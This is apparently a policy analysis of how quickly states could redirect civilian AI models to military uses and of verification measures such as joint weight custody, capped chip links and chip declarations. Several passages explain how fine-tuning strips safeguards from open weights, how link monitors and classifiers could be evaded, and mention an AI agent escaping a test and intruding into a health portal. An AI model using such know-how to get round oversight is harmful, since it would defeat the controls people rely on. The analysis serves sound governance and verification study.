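If design takes four years of a twelve-year programme and AI makes it seven times faster, the total falls to 8 + 4/7, or about 8.6 years. Making the design instant would save only another seven months. The Department of Energy names large metal castings and forgings as a bottleneck and wants AI to help with those too. That could cut some of the other eight years, but a foundry would still have to make the castings.

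The detection delay of six months to three years is an assumption. The rival needs a year to respond if it can adapt existing defences, or four years if it has to produce a new weapon on the rapid nuclear schedule. If the research produces software for attacking computers, none of this physical work is needed, and the cyber estimate applies instead.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table varies one input at a time. Each cell gives the middle case in days, with the range in brackets.

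| Change | Cyber operations | Intelligence and targeting | Drones | Weapons research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −47 (−113 to +19) | +120 (−240 to +480) | +215 (−180 to +610) | +1,110 (−1,795 to +4,015) |
| Model already on military networks | −47 (−113 to +19) | −143 (−285 to 0) | +215 (−180 to +610) | +1,005 (−1,825 to +3,835) |
| Six months of hidden preparation | −63 (−114 to −11) | −60 (−300 to +300) | +35 (−360 to +430) | +930 (−1,975 to +3,835) |
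| Detection twice as fast | −23 (−71 to +25) | +173 (−150 to +495) | +268 (−90 to +625) | +1,429 (−1,248 to +4,105) |

Intelligence analysis is the only use where any of the three changes reverses the sign of the middle case. If the model is already on the army's networks, the army only has to connect it to one new task and practise, which is assumed to take 15 to 60 days. Even a quick rival then has no time to spare. Hidden preparation also reverses the sign if it lasts more than 120 days.

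None of the changes makes the cyber margin positive. Having the model on military networks makes no difference, because it shortens breakout time and detection delay equally. With hidden preparation, the unit is already inside the target when the order comes. The Department of Energy cites a real case, the Chinese operation Volt Typhoon, which gained access to critical American infrastructure in advance. The table assumes that nobody finds the intruders during the six months of preparation, although each month gives the rival another chance to find them. Faster detection helps most, but a middling rival would have to detect the conversion within a day and a half of the order. In the middle case the intrusion begins on day two, so the rival would need to see the change to the model itself rather than the intrusion.

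Drones keep a positive middle margin because six months of preparation removes less than half of the physical work. The middle margin would turn negative if the state already had a stock of drones with suitable chips, because it would then only have to adapt the model and test it in flight. If tests and training take 14 to 60 days, the middle margin falls to −151 days, within a range of −362 to +60. In this case the rival's best evidence is the size of the drone fleet and the type of chip in it, which the rival can study years before anyone adapts a model.

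For weapons research, the middle margin becomes negative if the state only modifies an existing weapon on a working production line. If fielding takes two years, as it did for the B61-13, the middle margin is −715 days, within a range of −1,795 to +365. The rival might not lose much by responding late, though, since a new version of an old bomb may add little to an arsenal. An analyst who thinks so should move the end point to the fielding of a weapon that would make a difference.

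### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer should first check whether someone has added overlapping steps together. In the middle case for drones, engineers spend 67 days adapting the model while others build the drones. Counting those days separately would raise the margin from +215 to +282 days and overstate the rival's warning. To avoid this, the reviewer can ask which earlier step each step has to wait for. Once the drones exist, the 67 days no longer overlap with construction, so leaving them out would understate the warning.

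Analysts also commonly mistake a demonstration for a fielded capability. If an analyst used the six months before Aires Tide's flights as the fielding time for weapons research, the middle margin would fall from +1,110 to −1,265 days. A company's announcement, a tender or a prototype at a trade fair is not a fielded capability either. For each date in an estimate, the reviewer should ask who could use the system on that day and for what.

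Old adoption times cause errors in the other direction. Microsoft's 18 months were a fair measure for intelligence agencies that had no isolated cloud able to run GPT-4, but they would badly overstate the time the same agencies need for a new model today. Using the original intelligence estimate for an army that has since built its network would give a middle margin of +120 days, when −143 is more accurate. Every adoption time therefore needs a date and a note of what the force had already built, and the reviewer should replace it when a later case from the same force is available.

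Every margin should appear with its range. The middle case for intelligence analysis gives four months of warning, but the range runs from eight months too late to sixteen months to spare. Breaking the range down by input shows where better evidence would help. Of the 720 days between the two ends, fielding time accounts for 480, detection for 150 and response for 90. For cyber operations, detection accounts for 73 of the 132 days. An intelligence service with one analyst available should have that person study how fast the other army adopts software if it fears better targeting, or how fast its own side traces intruders if it fears a cyberattack.

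## Measures that could lengthen the warning

A government that wants its declarations to reassure rivals could make conversion slower or easier to see. A measure helps only if it changes a term in the warning margin, and some of the best-developed proposals for controlling AI would change almost none of the terms when a state redirects a model it already has. The table gives rough judgments of the measures' effects on each term for the state in the worked estimates, except response time, which the rival can shorten by preparing its own defences.

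| Measure | Term | Warning it might add | Cost to civilian users | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower civilian models | Repurposing latency | None if the state can get a general model elsewhere | High | Available now |
| Weights that resist retraining | Repurposing latency | Hours to days | Low, unless users need the missing knowledge | Research |
| Joint custody of weights | Mainly detection delay | Up to seven weeks for cyber operations | Moderate | Years of development |
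| Inference-only chips, fixed groups, capped links | Repurposing latency | None, or about two days if the weights change | Low to moderate | Small prototypes of caps |
| Limits on weapons platforms | Fielding time | About a year for drones | Very low | Old methods, little political support |
| Separate military and civilian models | Fielding time | Weeks to several months | Very low | Possible now |
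| Declared sites and chip counts | Detection delay | None for chips already declared | Moderate | Partly developed |
| Watching military networks and purchases | Detection delay | Weeks to months | None | Available now |

### Restrictions on the model

One of Hickey's suggestions is to limit how general some models are. A hospital would use a model trained only on medical work, and an outsider could tell from its narrow abilities that an army had little use for it. The state would not have to widen that model if it could get another, however, so the easier route sets the delay:

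repurposing latency = the shorter of (time to undo the restriction, time to obtain another suitable model)

Training a new leading model would take about five months by the earlier estimate, but a state can download an open one in a day. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, put the leading open models only several months behind the leading closed ones. The narrow hospital model therefore denies the state only a few months of progress. A hospital that now uses one model for records, letters and scheduling would need three narrow ones. Narrow models also help least in software, where warning is shortest, because software firms and cyber units both want a model that finds faults in code.

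Developers can also try to make weights resist further training, so that a state cannot quickly restore an ability they removed or suppressed. Safeguards added to a finished model have performed poorly so far. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models, five of which had extra defences of this kind, and scored each model's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1. Under the most damaging change they tried, every model scored above 0.74 while losing at most a tenth of its performance on a general test. They also cite a review which found that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps or more, but that the best ones lasted several hundred in independent tests.

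Leaving dual-use knowledge out of a model's training data works better than adding safeguards later. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dual-use biology from the training data of several small models. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added later could resist. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the training computation, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

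This is a real advance against a small group with a few chips, but it gives hardly any warning against a state. By the earlier approximation, training a model of 200 billion parameters on 300 million tokens takes about 250 chip-hours, or four hours on 64 chips. A hundred times as much training would take a thousand chips about a day. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that most work on such defences assumes an attacker with less than 1 percent of the original training resources, whereas a state might spend more than the original cost if it could do so in secret.

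Filtering has other limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the request. A laboratory developing vaccines may need some of the biology that a filter removes, and a software firm would lose much of what it pays for if a filter removed everything about security flaws. Scher and Thiergart add that an advanced model may work out things it was never trained on. They also considered training models to refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. They estimated that this would take one to a hundred years to develop, with a question mark after the hundred. A developer who holds the weights might also be able to train the refusal away.

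### Joint custody of the weights

Under joint custody, neither the state nor its rival could copy or run the weights alone. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar arrangement, in which strong security keeps the weights inside a data centre and inspectors watch the building closely. The rival would write a classifier, a small program that reads each request and answer, and the host would have to run it. The classifier would report only whether the content was permitted, so most patient records would stay private, though a committee from several countries might have to read whatever it flagged. Scher and Thiergart think this would take one or two years to develop and add less than a tenth to the cost of running the model.

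The classifier could miss most violations and still be useful. If it had an independent 1 percent chance of catching each forbidden request, and an attack took 300 such requests, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 percent. Defining what is forbidden is harder. Scher and Thiergart observe that a ban on all cybersecurity content would be easier to enforce than a ban on attacks, but it would stop software firms from using the model to check their own code.

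Under custody, a rival would know at once if a state expelled the inspectors and took over the building. Custody would not delay a determined state for long, since the state could do both within a day. In the middle case for cyber operations, breakout takes 17.5 days and the response takes 16, so immediate notice would move the margin from −47 days to about +1.5. A day and a half is very little to rely on, but no other measure improves the margin for cyber operations as much.

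Custody fails if anyone kept a copy of the weights from before it began, so inspectors would need to be present from the start of training. They would also have to stop copies from leaving later. Some developers already limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold their weights. At one megabyte a second, the 200-gigabyte model would take 2.3 days to leave over the network, but an engineer could still carry it out on a pocket-sized drive.

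### Limits on chips and their links

Several proposals would make computing capacity suitable for running models but unsuitable for training large ones. Chip makers could build chips that can only run models. Operators could divide existing chips into fixed groups, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of about 128 chips, and they think the slow links could make a large training run take a hundred times longer, so a run of 145 days would last about forty years.

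The links matter because training sends far more data between groups of chips than inference does. In training, many groups work on different pieces of text, and each computes corrections to the model's weights that must be combined with the others' before the groups can continue. For a model of 200 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is 400 gigabytes. Sending it takes about eight seconds over a link of 400 gigabits a second and 4.6 days over a link capped at one megabyte a second. A training run normally needs many thousands of these exchanges. In inference, each group answers its own requests and has nothing to combine with the others.

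Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the traffic between two linked computers with two chips each. Training sent an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between them, while answering text requests sent about 10 kilobytes a second. Generating images came closest to their proposed cap of one megabyte a second, peaking at 700 kilobytes. A training method designed to communicate rarely cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still more than a hundred times the cap, and the monitor detected them.

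The same cap barely affects a state that wants to redirect inference. Each agent in AISI's Zero Energy test handled about 1,300 tokens a second, or 2.6 kilobytes at two bytes per token. A group of 128 chips could run about 35 such agents by the cautious estimate used earlier. Even if every token crossed the link, they would use less than a tenth of the permitted traffic. An agent attacking a power company would look to the monitor like one checking a customer's code. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their method cannot distinguish one model's inference from another's.

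Over the capped link, the 200 gigabytes of weights for a different model would take 2.3 days to reach a group of chips, instead of minutes. But civilian operators also have to load new versions, so Scher and Thiergart would let a physical switch restore the fast link periodically, for example every 48 hours. Fine-tuning can also produce a small file of changes to weights that the chips already hold. If that file were 1 percent of the full size, it would load over the capped link in about half an hour. The cap would not prevent the fine-tuning itself, and one group of 128 chips could finish the job estimated earlier at 830 chip-hours in about six and a half hours.

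*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, by the vendor Lucid Computing, proposes making each group of chips just large enough to run a model of a fixed maximum size. This would limit the size of any model redirected to military use, but hospitals and other civilian customers would face the same limit until someone rebuilt the data centre.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install simple software to monitor and cap links in a few person-weeks. But the operator could easily falsify the software's reports, and their experiment used only four chips. They also warn that caps may not hinder reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets demanding conditions for slowing training by checking inference, such as erasing the chips' memory every few minutes, and its author knew of no prototype that met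 them. Inference-only chips are at an earlier stage, and Scher and Thiergart list them among the projects that governments would have to start well in advance.

Limits on the size of each data centre would be even weaker. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem* concludes that a developer could feasibly spread one very large training run over dozens of sites thousands of kilometres apart. In its example, 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre connect new data centres beside 23 power stations. Inspectors would therefore have to cap the links between sites as well as within them.

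### Limits on weapons and on military models

Hickey thought states would do better to bargain over things that outsiders can tell apart. They could limit how armed forces combine general-purpose models with missiles, autonomous weapons and other platforms, or revise existing arms agreements to account for what the models add. He considered this easier to verify than rules about the models, though still very difficult in the political climate of 2024.

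In the worked estimate for drones, a stock of drones with suitable chips shortened the rival's warning by about a year. An agreement against stockpiling would preserve that year. It would not burden hospitals or software firms, but it might burden makers of delivery drones if their aircraft could also carry weapons.

Inspectors have long counted weapons, and have sometimes had to tell very similar ones apart. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, the INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage, and inspectors distinguished them by measuring the neutrons they gave off. But Hickey doubted that inspectors could confirm which AI model a weapon was using, since its owner can change the software after inspectors leave. A workable limit would have to cover the number of drones and their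 onboard computing power.

Agreeing on platform limits may be harder than counting the platforms. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) is fairly optimistic about some AI agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons. Platform limits also do nothing to restrict cyberattacks and very little to restrict intelligence analysis, because neither needs a new platform.

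For intelligence analysis, the more promising measure is to keep the civilian model out of the armed forces, which would instead use a separate line of models with different weights and preferably a different supplier. In the worked estimate, the middle margin fell from +120 days to −143 when the declared model was already on military networks, so full separation could preserve almost nine months.

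That figure is too high if the army has a good model of its own, because it would only have to change suppliers. Changing suppliers took the Pentagon up to seven months, but might take only weeks on a platform built for easy replacement. If the military model were as capable as the civilian one, the army would have no reason to convert anything. Separation is therefore most informative when the military model is clearly weaker, but armies will be least willing to accept that.

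A government could immediately use its contracts to require separate civilian and military model lines. The only cost to civilian users would be the loss of any military money that supports their supplier. American practice is moving the other way. Besides the Pentagon's own agreements with AI companies, Help Net Security lists partnerships between Anduril and OpenAI, Palantir and Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin and Meta. A rival would also struggle to confirm the separation, because only a comparison of the weight files would show whether the military model was a renamed copy of the civilian one.

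### Declared chips and military purchases

The most ambitious plan for declarations is "Plan A", which the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios, recommends in *AI 2040*. In this plan, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Gan summarises it, the two governments agree in 2029 not to race, and they pause development from 2035. During the pause, each declares its computing capacity, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

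The count would begin with the supply chain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, chip makers would sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would monitor them. Inspectors would find most existing chips in giant data centres, which are hard to hide, and trace the rest through the manufacturers' customer records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent.

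That might be enough to prevent the largest secret training runs. *Is a pause enforceable*, a summary of Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), suggests that hidden capacity probably can't be detected below the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, a standard AI chip, and that active concealment could raise this threshold. A pause would then be enforceable only as long as a dangerous training run needed more capacity than the threshold. Inference needs far less capacity than training, and by the earlier cautious estimate, 10,000 hidden chips could run more than 2,700 attacking agents.

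A state can redirect a declared model by changing only the requests, leaving the number of chips and their location as declared. Inspectors would need a log of what the chips do to notice the change. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which each data centre records its work and inspectors re-run a sample to confirm the record. The re-runs would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trusted, which they consider hard to achieve. Even a perfect re-run would confirm only that the declared model gave a certain answer to a certain request. If the request was to find a way into a network, the inspectors would still have to judge whether the network belonged to a customer or a target.

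Civilian users would bear some of the burden of these measures through inspections and refitted hardware, and perhaps eventually through restrictions on their own computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that if production of consumer hardware were on course to double, Plan A might require tradable limits on it, or chips redesigned so that nobody could use them to train AI. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the two governments would still have to trust the declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors. He adds that, according to the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not yet exist. Plan A's supporters could reply that all verification requires some trust, and that counting chips reduces how much each side needs. This is a fair reply for training, but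 a chip count would leave most of the uncertainty about redirected inference.

A rival can learn more about conversion by watching the armed forces, where the slower steps take place. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to detect secret training and secret data centres, several of which would suit this purpose. Customs records can show unusual shipments of chips, and financial records can show who paid for them. Insiders can report what these records leave out. The American financial markets regulator, for example, pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information.

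None of these methods burdens civilian users, and intelligence agencies already use most of them. In the worked estimates, halving the detection delay added 53 days to the middle margin for both intelligence analysis and drones, and 24 days for cyber operations. However, Wasil and colleagues note that the state can respond by using shell companies, relying on older or locally made chips, or keeping the number of people involved small. The last of these is a particular danger because a cyberattack may require only a small team.

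The declaring state could make watching easier by keeping civilian data centres away from military bases. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible within one or two years, because inspectors could then visit without seeing military secrets. A rival would also have less reason to wonder about a new cable between a data centre and a base, because there should be none.

### A target breakout time for new models

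A proposal published online in September 2026, shortly before the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, would use breakout time to decide how capable AI models may become. It is based on the one-year standard that negotiators set for Iran. Governments would permit a model only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would need at least two to three years to develop gravely dangerous AI, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons.

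Under one proposal, institutions would have at least one real year to react, and preferably longer, because the estimate could be badly wrong. Progress also speeds up as models help to build their successors, so going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to the danger point takes less time than going from 60 to 80. Governments could lengthen the warning by lowering the permitted capability or the number of chips anyone may hold. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, governments would tighten the limits again.

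One author proposes destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1 models, believing that developers were already only one or two years from fully self-improving AI. This would disrupt hospitals and software firms more than any other measure, since they would lose the models they use. It would also reduce the available capability only to the level of the best open models, because anyone may already have copied their weights.

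Two to three years is well above the 6.9-month window that Gan's example requires, but it is the time needed to progress from a permitted model to a more dangerous one, not the time needed to redirect the permitted model. A measure can change one of these times without changing the other.

| Measure | Time to build a more dangerous model | Time to redirect an existing one |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer chips | Longer | Unchanged, but fewer copies can run |
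| Slower links between groups of chips | Longer | Unchanged, or about two days longer for new weights |
| Destroying the strongest models | Longer | Unchanged, but the remaining models are weaker |
| Fewer weapons platforms | Unchanged | Longer for uses that need them |
| No civilian models on military networks | Unchanged | Longer for intelligence analysis |

Halving a state's chips might add many months to its next large training run. It would also cut the number of attacking agents the state could run on redirected chips from 380 to 190, but those agents could still start the same afternoon. A limit on drones could delay a new squadron by a year without slowing researchers building a more dangerous model in a civilian laboratory.

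A low enough capability limit can still protect a rival from redirection. A limit set between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, for example, would have kept the ability to solve Zero Energy out of every civilian service. A state could still have redirected the weaker model in a day, but would have gained less. The limit does not help with tasks the permitted model can already do well, such as sorting intelligence reports.

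A long pause could even shorten the warning of redirection. If development stops for three years, armed forces have three years to bring the permitted model onto their own networks, long enough to make the middle margin for intelligence analysis negative. The rival could lose its warning of a new military use while the pause met its target, with every chip accounted for and no new model in training.

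## What declarations are worth when conversion is quick

At the disarmament conference that the League of Nations opened in Geneva in February 1932, governments negotiated over civilian airliners, which they thought an enemy could convert to military use within hours.

### Airliners at Geneva

Many people in Britain between the wars expected the next war to open with an air attack that could wreck London and force a surrender within weeks. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told the House of Commons in November 1932 that "The bomber will always get through". Holman (2009), in *World police for world peace*, notes that Baldwin also spoke favourably in that speech, if without much hope, of abolishing air forces and putting civil aviation under international control. The two ideas went together because, if every country scrapped its bombers, the one with the most airliners might have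 the strongest air force left.

The British worried most about Germany. The Treaty of Versailles had banned it from having military aircraft, but its airlines dominated central Europe. British airliners flew less than a third as many miles as German ones in 1928, according to Holman's blog, Airminded (2006). P. R. C. Groves, a British officer who had helped to monitor German disarmament, argued in 1922 that any aeroplane able to carry passengers could carry the same weight of bombs as far and as fast. He also wanted the government to subsidise British airlines so that they could form the basis of a huge bomber fleet in wartime.

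Holman writes that people feared an aggressor could add hundreds of bombers to its air force in days or even hours by converting civil aircraft. The League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) records the French delegation's view that fitting weapons to a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one. *All Warlike* (1934), in New Zealand's Poverty Bay Herald, described a French experiment in which commercial aeroplanes left an airport and returned a few hours later as fighting machines. The newspaper had the story third-hand, so it is weak evidence that such quick conversion was possible, though better evidence that people believed it was.

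The French proposed a technical rule and an international institution. The rule would limit the size of the aircraft that countries and their citizens could own, by empty weight for aeroplanes and by volume for airships. The delegation admitted that the conference might also have to limit engine power. International unions would own larger transport aircraft and supervise the companies that ran the air routes, which would use pilots from all the member countries. The League could requisition the fleet to act against an aggressor, so the plan relied on the same ease of conversion that it was meant to guard against. Fourteen years later, Barnard and colleagues proposed similar international ownership for dangerous nuclear plants.

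Cambridge Blog's *Technological internationalism* (2021) describes proposals that went further and would have handed bombers as well as large airliners over to the League. Zaidi (2021) argues in *The Shape of Things to Come* that British thinking on aviation had become more radical by the early 1930s, and that internationalists now hoped to use aviation to transform relations between states.

The conference adopted none of these plans. In February 1933 Anthony Eden presented a British proposal to abolish military aviation and control civil aviation. *Regulation of Aviation*, a press report from that month, records the American delegate's reply that his country's geographical position made such control neither feasible nor desirable. Britain itself was half-hearted because it wanted to keep bombers for policing its empire. Scovill's thesis on British air policy adds that the leaders of the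 air service feared a ban on military aircraft because several countries had much larger commercial fleets. They also feared that France might have too much influence over international airlines, the obvious remedy. Germany walked out of the conference in October 1933. When a member of parliament asked in June 1935 about reviving the aviation plan, Eden answered that it would serve no useful purpose without a wider understanding first (Hansard 1935).

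The fleets of converted airliners never appeared. Airlines wanted aircraft that were cheap to run, while air forces wanted speed, so by the late 1930s most airliners would have been easy targets for fighters. Germany did use Ju 52 transports as bombers in Spain and Poland, but it had not taken them from its airlines. This divergence was hard to foresee, and The Spectator (1935) still found no fundamental difference in how efficiently civil and military aircraft carried bombs. The claimed conversion times may have been about right for fitting bombs to an airliner, but they were a poor guide to how soon a country could have bombers able to reach a defended city.

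Holman's *The Shadow of the Airliner* treats the idea of the "commercial bomber" as a tool of argument as much as a forecast, since campaigners for disarmament and for rearmament both used it. An estimate of how quickly civilian AI can be converted to military use can serve either cause today.

Governments at the Geneva disarmament conference did not need declarations to know how civil aircraft were being used, because airlines published timetables and sold tickets. The conference's air commission still agreed that any limit on air forces depended on measures to stop countries from using civil aircraft for war. This is good evidence about the value of declarations of use, because even near certainty about the present use was not enough to make those measures unnecessary.

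AI may be a harder case than aircraft in one respect. Airliners and bombers became distinct designs within a few years because their buyers wanted different things, whereas a software firm and a cyber unit want much the same things from a model. Separation is more plausible for drones, because a model that has to run on a small chip in the air may come to look quite different from one that serves hospitals.

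### Rivals who could all rearm

If every rival can convert quickly, perhaps none gains much by starting. Jonathan Schell made the nuclear version of this argument in *The Abolition* (1984). He proposed that the nuclear powers destroy their weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them. A government that cheated would expect the others to rebuild too, so the threat of retaliation would remain even without the weapons. He would also have allowed defences, which could blunt an attack with the few bombs a cheat managed to make first. In the 1990s Michael Mazarr developed a related scheme of "virtual nuclear arsenals", in which states would keep the parts of their weapons in separate places under inspection and would need time to assemble them before use.

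Thomas Schelling, an economist and theorist of deterrence, rejected this sort of reasoning in *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009). He expected a dozen or so countries to keep and rehearse plans for rebuilding nuclear weapons at the shortest notice, and to choose targets for preemptive strikes on one another's nuclear facilities. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", he wrote, because whoever finished the first few weapons could coerce the others or attack before they were ready.

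A small example with invented numbers shows where the two sides differ. Each government either waits or converts, and the numbers are its payoffs.

| | Rival waits | Rival converts |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | −20 |
| **Convert** | −2 | −10 |

Converting alone costs 2, because the rival survives, catches up and retaliates. That is Schell's assumption, and a government that trusts its rival will wait. But suppose it thinks there is a probability p that the rival is already converting. Waiting then costs 20p on average, and converting costs 2(1 − p) + 10p. Waiting is better only if

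20p < 2(1 − p) + 10p, or p < 1/6

So peace holds until something makes each government think there is more than about a 17 percent chance that the other will convert. Both then have reason to convert, even though neither wanted to. If the loss from being late is 12 instead of 20, the threshold rises to 50 percent. The situation Schelling feared arises if converting alone brings a gain of 2 instead of a loss, because a government should then convert whatever it believes about its rival.

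A declaration of use can change p but not the payoffs. The military use determines whether the payoffs favour waiting. The entries below are judgments.

| Condition | Cyber operations | Intelligence analysis | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals convert at equal speed | Plausible if both have strong models and trained units | Only if both armies already use such models | Only with similar stocks of suitable drones |
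| Moving first brings little advantage | Doubtful, since the damage can come within hours | Likely in peacetime, doubtful in a war | Depends on the other side's air defences |
| The slower side can still respond | Usually, though it may lose computing capacity | Yes, unless the war is short | Yes, if its factories and stocks survive |

A rival that converts its AI only in response to another's conversion will finish later, even if both work at the same speed. Schell's argument depends on this delay being harmless. The delay probably is harmless for intelligence analysis in peacetime, but an attacker that knows of an unrepaired flaw in a power company's software has a reason to act quickly, since the flaw loses its value once somebody repairs it.

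Of the conditions, AI best meets the one that the slower side survive an attack, because a state can store copies of its model weights in many places. If it keeps five copies and each has an independent 30 percent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. But large data centres are much harder to hide or duplicate, and the copies are of little use without chips.

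Nuclear powers can retaliate against each other without AI. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even AI able to match people across most tasks would not allow a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could test such a strike realistically, and the defender has countermeasures such as decoys. His argument is persuasive about disarming strikes but less reassuring about a cyberattack that closes hospitals for a week, because a threat to answer that with nuclear weapons is hard to believe.

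Leaders may also act on mistaken beliefs. Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders think the technology can do, so fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike is impossible. In the example above, such a leader would overestimate p or the cost of being late.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a proposed deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state that bids for dominance in AI. This threat could make unilateral conversion less attractive. But each state would have to prepare in peacetime to attack the others' computing facilities, which would mean drawing up something close to the list of targets that Schelling predicted.

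### Convertibility as a source of influence

A state may want its rivals to know that it could convert. Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) studies how states bargain with nuclear programmes. A state that could build a bomb can demand concessions in return for not doing so, but its rivals must believe both its threat to build one and its promise to stop. The threat requires some capability, but the promise becomes harder to believe as that capability grows. Volpe therefore expects a state to have the most leverage when its programme is neither too far from a weapon nor too close to one.

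By this reasoning, a general-purpose model that a cyber unit can redirect in a day gives a state little to bargain with. Rivals would believe a threat to redirect it, but they would have little reason to trust a promise not to. In 2015, Iran could ship out uranium and store centrifuges under seal, but a state that deletes a copy of its model's weights cannot prove that it has no others. Chips and drones are better suited to such bargains because inspectors can count them.

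In *Influence without Arms* (2024), Matthew Fuhrmann argues that a state without nuclear weapons can deter attack if it has the means to make them. It can threaten to build a bomb if attacked, threaten to retaliate once it has one, or leave the attacker unsure how close it is to having one. He thinks this works best for states that are not actively seeking a bomb, because seeking one may provoke the attack the state hoped to prevent. Iran's breakout time had fallen to a week or two before June 2025, but this did not deter Israel or the United States from attacking.

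The threat to retaliate later carries over to AI if the slower side keeps its models and chips. Doubt about how close a state is to a military capability also carries over easily. It may deter a rival, or it may lead the rival to assume the worst and convert its own models. Declaring that hospitals use 100,000 chips can strengthen either reaction, since the rival learns how much capacity the state could redirect.

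### What the US–China dialogue has produced

Confidence-building measures, such as exchanges of information, make states less likely to misread one another without limiting what they may own. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control on AI and that these measures are more practical. Their case rests largely on the Cold War record, but they acknowledge that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that experts can check independently, while methods for examining the inside of a neural network cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. An exchange of information about AI would have to be useful even though neither side could confirm most of it.

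The American and Chinese governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss military AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that more than two years passed without another official dialogue on AI. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart the talks, and at their September summit the two governments announced a channel for reporting serious incidents.

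Most of the channel's details were still missing two months later. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to pass on. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process".

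Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an understanding on military AI, which he counted among the trip's main achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both his account and that of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. According to Bessent, the understanding was that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

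The American version is much more specific, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding, so there is no agreed text to settle the difference. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

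Even a precise rule about human control would not lengthen the warning of a conversion, because an officer could approve every step of a cyberattack by a model that had been serving software firms that morning. The incident channel might help more, but with accidents rather than conversions. For example, Australia could have learned sooner about the intrusion into its health portal from a message that an AI agent had escaped from a test. But a state that had ordered an attack could send the same message, so the recipient would still have to investigate.

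### Whether declarations mislead

People who distrust declarations of use argue that they invite unwarranted confidence. A careful rival would avoid that mistake, but would learn almost nothing from a declaration. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a state is preparing a conversion. A peaceful state would declare civilian uses 95 percent of the time, and one preparing a conversion would do so 90 percent of the time, because the declaration is true and the state loses nothing by making it. Hearing the declaration should lower the rival's estimate only from 5 to about 4.7 percent.

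A declaration does harm if officials treat it as a reason to watch less closely, and it does the most harm where a rival would otherwise have been warned in time. In the worked estimate for intelligence analysis, the middle margin was +120 days, with a detection delay of 105 days. If a relaxed rival took twice as long to notice, the margin would fall to +15 days. For cyber operations it would fall from −47 days to about −96 days, which matters less because the warning was already too late.

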